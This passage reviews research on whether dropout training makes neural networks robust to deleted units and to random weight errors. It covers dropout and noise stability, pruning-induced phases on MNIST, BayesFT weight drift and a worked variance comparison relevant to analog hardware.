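Dropout most directly trains a network to work with missing units, which is different from tolerating small errors in all the weights at once. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) define versions of both kinds of robustness in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, while studying why separately trained networks can often be joined by a path of weights along which the loss stays low.

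Kuditipudi and colleagues call a network dropout-stable if we can delete at least half of the units in each hidden layer, rescale the rest, and keep the loss almost unchanged. (The full definition also requires this when the deletions start at a later layer.) Only one choice of units has to work, so a dropout-stable network may still fail under most random masks. The network also doesn't have to be trained with dropout. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST without it, kept the best of 20 random deletions for each setting, and found that the networks were fairly dropout-stable.

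Noise stability is more demanding and requires that an error in one layer's output have little effect on later layers. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, a wide noise-stable network is also dropout-stable. Deleting units adds noise to the next layer's input, but in a wide layer the errors from many deleted units partly cancel.

A dropout-stable network can still be sensitive to noise. In the toy network of four units, one perfect fit used a single unit with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Deleting the three idle units has no effect, so the network is dropout-stable. Yet noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every weight raises its average loss by about 1, as much as if the output were always zero. Even noise stability in this sense doesn't guarantee that a network would pass the Sandia test, because it concerns errors in a layer's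 output, not simultaneous errors in all the weights.

A network trained with dropout can stay accurate when parts of it are deleted, whether at random or by careful choice. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 using dropout that deleted whole filters, at rates of 0.25 in the first three layers and 0.5 in the others. The network scored 92% on the test images with dropout off and 91% with it on.

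In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) measured this kind of robustness more systematically. They trained networks on 10,000 to 60,000 MNIST images and varied the drop rate separately for training and testing. For each setting, they averaged over 20 training runs and 100 random masks per trained network, then checked whether the test loss rose or fell as the training set grew.

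For networks trained at a drop rate of 0.1, more training data lowered the loss when the test drop rate was below about 0.6 and raised it when the rate was higher. When 70% of the units were dropped at test time, networks trained at rates below about 0.25 got worse with more data, and those trained at rates between 0.25 and 0.7 got better. At still higher training rates, the networks failed to learn, and the amount of data made little difference. The same three patterns appeared in networks of different widths and depths.

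A network trained with stronger dropout can therefore lose more units and still benefit from more data, which matters for pruning. But practical pruning methods usually choose what to remove instead of deleting units at random, so a network may still work after much more pruning than these thresholds suggest. The language models trained with layer dropout in the previous section similarly tolerated missing layers. None of these experiments tested small errors in the remaining weights.

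### Comparing dropout with weight noise

A brief search found no experiment that trains the same network with binary dropout, Gaussian dropout and weight noise and compares its accuracy when the weights are perturbed. Sung and colleagues compared dropout, DropConnect and weight noise, but measured accuracy only on clean weights. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, DropConnect in the fully connected layer gave 92.18%, almost the same as ordinary training, while their paired weight noise gave 92.62%. On CIFAR-100, dropout in that layer did not improve accuracy at any dropout rate. This comparison favours weight noise partly because they could apply it to the convolutional layers, where DropConnect made training fail.

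The nearest test of dropout on perturbed accuracy comes from Ye, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *BayesFT*. They multiplied every weight θ of a trained network by its own random factor:

θ → θe^λ, with λ normal, mean 0 and variance σ².

At σ = 0.6, about two thirds of the factors lie between 0.55 and 1.8. A factor can't change a weight's sign or set it to zero. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, dropout significantly improved accuracy under this drift. Normalisation layers generally made it worse, and so did additional layers. (Depth had the opposite effect in the Sandia study, where the best perturbed accuracy at a test noise of 0.07 rose from 51.1% for a network of 9 layers to 64.9% for one of 50. Those were residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its input.)

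Ye and colleagues then built a method that searches for the best dropout rate in each layer. On MNIST, its fully connected network lost no accuracy up to σ = 0.6, while networks trained by other methods began to lose accuracy at about 0.2. Dropout may not account for all of the improvement, because the published algorithm also trains the weights on the loss under random drift, which is a form of weight noise. The simpler experiment with dropout alone is better evidence of dropout's effect, but Ye and colleagues present it only in plots. One of the other methods trained against worst-case weight changes and did about as well as ordinary training, which is consistent with SAM's poor results under strong random noise.

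Theory gives some reason to expect dropout to help against this kind of drift. In the toy network, dropout and multiplicative weight noise had penalties of the same form, so training with either should encourage the network to spread its computation across units. For small noise, Gaussian dropout should help about as much as binary dropout with the same variance, though no experiment here has tested this.

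Noise scaled to the largest weight in a filter is a harder case. Suppose a unit receives 100 activations of 1, one through a weight of 1 and the others through weights of 0.1. Weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 times the largest weight gives the unit's sum a variance of 100 × 0.07² = 0.49. Dropout with a keep probability of 0.8 gives almost the same variance, 0.25 × (1² + 99 × 0.1²) = 0.50. But half of the variance from dropout comes from the large weight, compared with a hundredth of the variance from weight noise. Training with dropout can reduce the noise from dropout by spreading the large weight over several inputs, but errors on a chip would still affect all the small weights.

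Rasch and colleagues cite an earlier study as suggesting that it matters little for analog chips whether training adds noise to the inputs, the outputs or the weights. This similarity in the total noise may explain why. Weight errors reach a unit only through its weighted sum, so activation noise of the right size can reproduce much of their effect. The work they cite didn't use dropout, though, and Rasch and colleagues themselves draw weight noise from the device's expected programming errors, which depend on the stored value.

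Weight decay could also distort a comparison, because it balances a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and, as the toy network showed, dropout does not. An experiment on dropout and robustness should therefore keep weight decay the same for every method, or tune it separately for each.
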